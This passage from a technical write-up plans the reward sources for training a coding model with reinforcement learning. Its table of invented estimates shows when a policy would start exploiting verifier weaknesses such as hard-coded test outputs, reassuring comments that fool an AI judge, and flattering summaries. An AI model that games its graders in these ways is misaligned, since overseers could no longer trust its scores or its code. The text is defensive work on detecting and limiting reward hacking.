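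This remedy needs many trusted judgments. With 256 responses per step and 500 steps, using the perfect verifier every 10 steps takes 12,800 judgments, and every 2 steps takes 64,000. The 3,000 expert judgments in the coding case would cover fewer than 12 steps. A slower but more thorough test suite is a more realistic trusted checker, although it would also miss some errors.

### A worked assignment

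The procedure below combines findings from different models and tasks. No study has tested it as a whole, and the estimates for the four sources are invented. Suppose the developer plans 300 reinforcement learning steps with 256 programs each, or 76,800 in total.

1. Sample 20,000 programs from the starting policy. Run them through the training tests and a second suite with new inputs, which exposes programs that hard-code the expected outputs.
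2. Have experts check 500 of the programs, and compare their verdicts with those of the tests and the AI judge. Recheck some of the experts' own verdicts without a time limit, and compare user ratings of the released model with expert verdicts.
3. Add suspicious patterns to programs known to be bad and record how often each source accepts them. Use these rates and the sampled programs to calculate each pattern's exposure, as Lyu and colleagues did.
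4. Run a short pilot and estimate what share of later programs will differ from the stored ones in ways that matter to each source. This is the expected policy shift in the table.

If 100 of the 500 checked programs are good and 400 are bad, a false-positive rate of 15% is accurate to within about 3.5 percentage points, but a true-positive rate of 85% is accurate only to within about 7.

| Invented estimate | Unit tests | AI judge | Expert raters | User ratings |
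|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality judged | Correct output | Clarity and security | Subtle bugs and design | Satisfaction |
| Good programs accepted | 97% | 85% | 95% | 70% |
| Bad programs accepted | 6% | 15% | 5% | 50% |
| Riskiest known pattern | Hard-coded outputs | Reassuring comment | Tangled code | Flattering summary |
| Bad programs with the pattern, as a share of all programs | 0.02% | 1% | 0.5% | 5% |
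| How often the source accepts them | 100% | 90% | 20% | 80% |
| Exposure per step if used live | 0.05 | 2.3 | 0.26 | 10.2 |
| Cost per query | \$0.0005 | \$0.002 | \$10 | \$0 |
| Expected policy shift | 40% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| **Choice** | **Live** | **Fixed labels** | **Rounds** | **Measurement only** |

The unit tests should score programs live. Live scoring costs about \$38, and because a large shift is expected, many programs will be unlike any in a fixed dataset. At an exposure of 0.05, Lyu and colleagues' fitted formula predicts that exploitation would begin very roughly at step 6,000, far beyond the end of this run. If the hard-coded share were 1% instead of 0.02%, exposure would rise to 2.6 and the predicted start would fall to about step 107. In that case, the developer should add new test inputs before using the tests live.

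Having the AI judge score all 76,800 programs would be affordable at about \$154, but with an exposure of 2.3, the policy might start exploiting reassuring comments around step 120. Fixed labels should also stay relevant because the expected shift is small. The developer can sample eight programs for each of 5,000 tasks and discard those that fail the tests. If 20% pass, the judge scores about 8,000 programs for \$16, and tasks with at least two passing programs can provide DPO pairs.

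If the judge's expected shift were 40% instead of 10%, it should label new programs in rounds, with experts checking a sample from each round. Alternatively, with better instructions, the judge might accept only 2% of bad programs that contain reassuring comments, down from 90%. Live scoring would then be much safer, but it would add little if the shift stayed at 10%.

Having experts score every program would be too expensive, at \$768,000. After the 500 checks before training, 2,500 of the 3,000 expert judgments remain. The developer could use 1,000 for comparisons before the test-based stage, 1,000 for comparisons halfway through it and 500 for the final evaluation. Most comparisons should involve programs that pass the tests, especially those on which the judge is uncertain. Each batch of comparisons can provide pairs for a short stage of DPO. If the expected shift for the qualities that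 experts judge were 5% instead of 30%, the developer could collect all 2,000 comparisons before training and avoid pausing the run.

The developer should use user ratings only for measurement. They arrive after a model's release, so users can't score programs during training, and a reward model trained on the ratings might reward flattering summaries. Using them as fixed labels would limit this risk, but their $J$ is only 0.2, and the developer would lose a signal that training hasn't used. If ratings improved while expert verdicts stayed the same, that would be a warning sign. If the developer counted only users who had run the program, the share of bad programs accepted might fall from 50% to 10%. This would raise $J$ to 0.6, high enough to consider using the ratings as fixed labels.

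The developer would begin with DPO on the judge's labels and the first expert batch, then start reinforcement learning with the tests. At step 150, experts compare the second batch and flag any hard-coded outputs. Error rates can change substantially between checks. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. The second suite can also replace the training tests on every tenth step, though the arithmetic experiments suggest this might not stop a collapse.

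A pattern that appears in none of the 20,000 sampled programs could still make up to 0.015% of the policy's output. If the tests always accepted it, its exposure would be about 0.04, and by the same formula exploitation would start at about step 8,000. A 300-step run is probably safe, but a run as long as R1-Zero's would need further audits.
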